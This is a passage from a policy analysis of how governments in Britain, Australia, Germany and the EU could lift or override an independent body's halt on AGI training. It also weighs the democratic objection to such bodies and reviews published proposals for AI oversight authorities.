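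Ministers could take a quieter and perhaps quicker route by pressing the body's chair to resign, as the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority did in January 2025, and appointing someone who would ask the board to reconsider. This needs no vote in Parliament. It could fail if the rest of the board held firm, or if a court found that the body had changed its decision without new evidence.

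In Australia the same bill would have to pass the Senate. If the Senate refused, the government could force the bill through only by dissolving both houses, which the constitution allows only after the Senate has rejected the bill twice, at least three months apart. An election would follow, and possibly a joint sitting of both houses, which has happened only once, in 1974. A hostile Senate could therefore keep the halt in place for well over three months.

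But an Australian government might not need a bill. If the founding Act let ministers grant exemptions by regulation, they could exempt the company at once. The regulation would stay in force until the Senate disallowed it, which the Senate can do only when it is sitting. After the May 2025 election, parliament did not meet until 22 July, 11 weeks later, which would be enough time for much of a training run. The Senate's protection would therefore depend on whether the Act let ministers grant exemptions.

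In Germany the first obstacle would be the coalition, because the cabinet would not send parliament a bill if a junior partner supported the halt. If the coalition were united, parliament could act very fast. In the financial crisis of October 2008, the cabinet agreed a bank rescue law on a Monday and it took effect that Saturday. The Bundesrat can object to most laws about federal bodies, but the Bundestag can normally override the objection with a majority of all its members. The Bundesrat can block a law outright only where the constitution requires its consent.

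Germany's Constitutional Court is a more serious risk to the timetable. In July 2023 it stopped the Bundestag from voting that week on a home heating law, because a member had complained that the coalition had left too little time to study it. The Bundestag passed the law in September, two months late. After a law passes, any state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the court to review it, though the court seldom suspends a law while it decides. A determined coalition would probably lift the order within three months, but a badly rushed bill could miss the deadline.

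All these national routes would be weaker if EU law gave the decision to an independent national body, as it does for energy network tariffs. The Bundestag could still pass its law. The European Commission could challenge it, but the energy case took years, and the company would have finished training before a challenge that long ended.

For the EU itself, the result depends on who issued the order. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to restrict a model, so a new Commission could withdraw its predecessor's decision without anyone else's approval. If a separate EU agency had issued the order, a new national government could not lift it alone. It could ask the EU courts to annul the order, which usually takes more than a year, although a judge can suspend a measure sooner. It could also seek a change in the law, but a contested change normally takes more than a year. The EU changed its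 spending rules in 17 days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but nearly everyone supported that change.

A separate EU agency would therefore protect the order best against one hostile government, provided the project was commercial. If the government took over the project and ran it solely for national security, the AI Act would no longer apply. The timings here all come from laws on steel, banks, heating and public spending, not from disputes about AI. A government that believed it was in a race for AGI might push harder than any of those cases suggests.

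### The democratic objection

Halting AGI could delay new medicines, slow economic growth or leave a country militarily weaker. People disagree about how to weigh these losses against the danger of AGI, and experts disagree about how great that danger is. One view is that, because of these disagreements, officials whom voters cannot remove should not decide the matter for everyone.

The majority in *Slaughter* made the general case against agency independence. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," the US Supreme Court held, quoting an earlier decision. The majority argued that voters should know whom to thank, blame and fire. It added that independence seldom frees an agency from politics and often makes it more dependent on Congress. That second argument applies less to parliamentary systems, where the government usually controls the legislature and the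 agency has no rival power to depend on.

European courts allow independent regulators but treat the democratic objection to them as a reason for care. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted independent banking supervisors in 2019, but held that independence from ministers weakens democratic legitimacy and therefore needs a specific justification and some compensation, such as duties to report to parliament. A body that could stop a government's own AGI project would need a very strong justification by that standard.

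One reply is to have ministers set the acceptable level of risk and a regulator enforce it, as the House of Commons business committee proposed. Elected politicians would then make the value judgment, though a new government could raise the accepted level. Requiring a parliamentary vote for any change would at least make the government do this in public.

Another reply is that the majority's own reasoning can support an independent overseer, because voters can fire a government only if elections remain fair. A government with sole control of AGI might use it to watch its opponents or manipulate the public, so an overseer of a state-run project would protect accountability, much as an independent electoral commission does. How convincing this is depends on how powerful one expects AGI to be, and studies of regulators cannot predict that.

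Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* suggests a more modest reply. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, she relied on more than a century in which Congress had chosen to create independent agencies. Elected legislators decided that some tasks were safer kept at a distance from the executive, and voters could elect others to reverse that decision. But a decision that is easy to reverse gives the body little protection, and making it harder to reverse lets past voters constrain present ones.

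A mandatory delay is a compromise between these positions. A law could let parliament lift any halt, but only after a fixed period in which the body publishes its evidence and outside experts respond. With a three-month wait, a government with a clear mandate would still get its way, and the public would know what risk it was accepting. In Britain, however, a majority could repeal the waiting period in the same Act that lifted the halt.

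### Proposals that address independence from ministers

Published proposals tend to protect oversight bodies more carefully from AI companies than from governments. In September 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license developers of the most advanced models. They wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, to stop companies from capturing it. Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss such a body's leaders at will.

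In Britain, Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI Authority, and reintroduced it in March 2025. The bill would require a minister to create the authority by regulations, so ministers would write most of the rules on who runs it and could rewrite them later with much less scrutiny than an Act receives. The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further by asking for a statutory regulator, but it also left most details of the regulator's independence open.

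In 2023, a group led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed that an international organisation should certify whole countries based on whether they enforce agreed safety standards on their own AI developers. Countries could refuse to trade in AI products with those that failed. This would give a national regulator some protection, because a government that dismantled it could lose its certificate and its companies could lose customers abroad. A similar commercial penalty protects utility regulators, but AI regulators lack one. The proposal covers only civilian AI, however, so a government could still run a military AGI project without risking its certificate.
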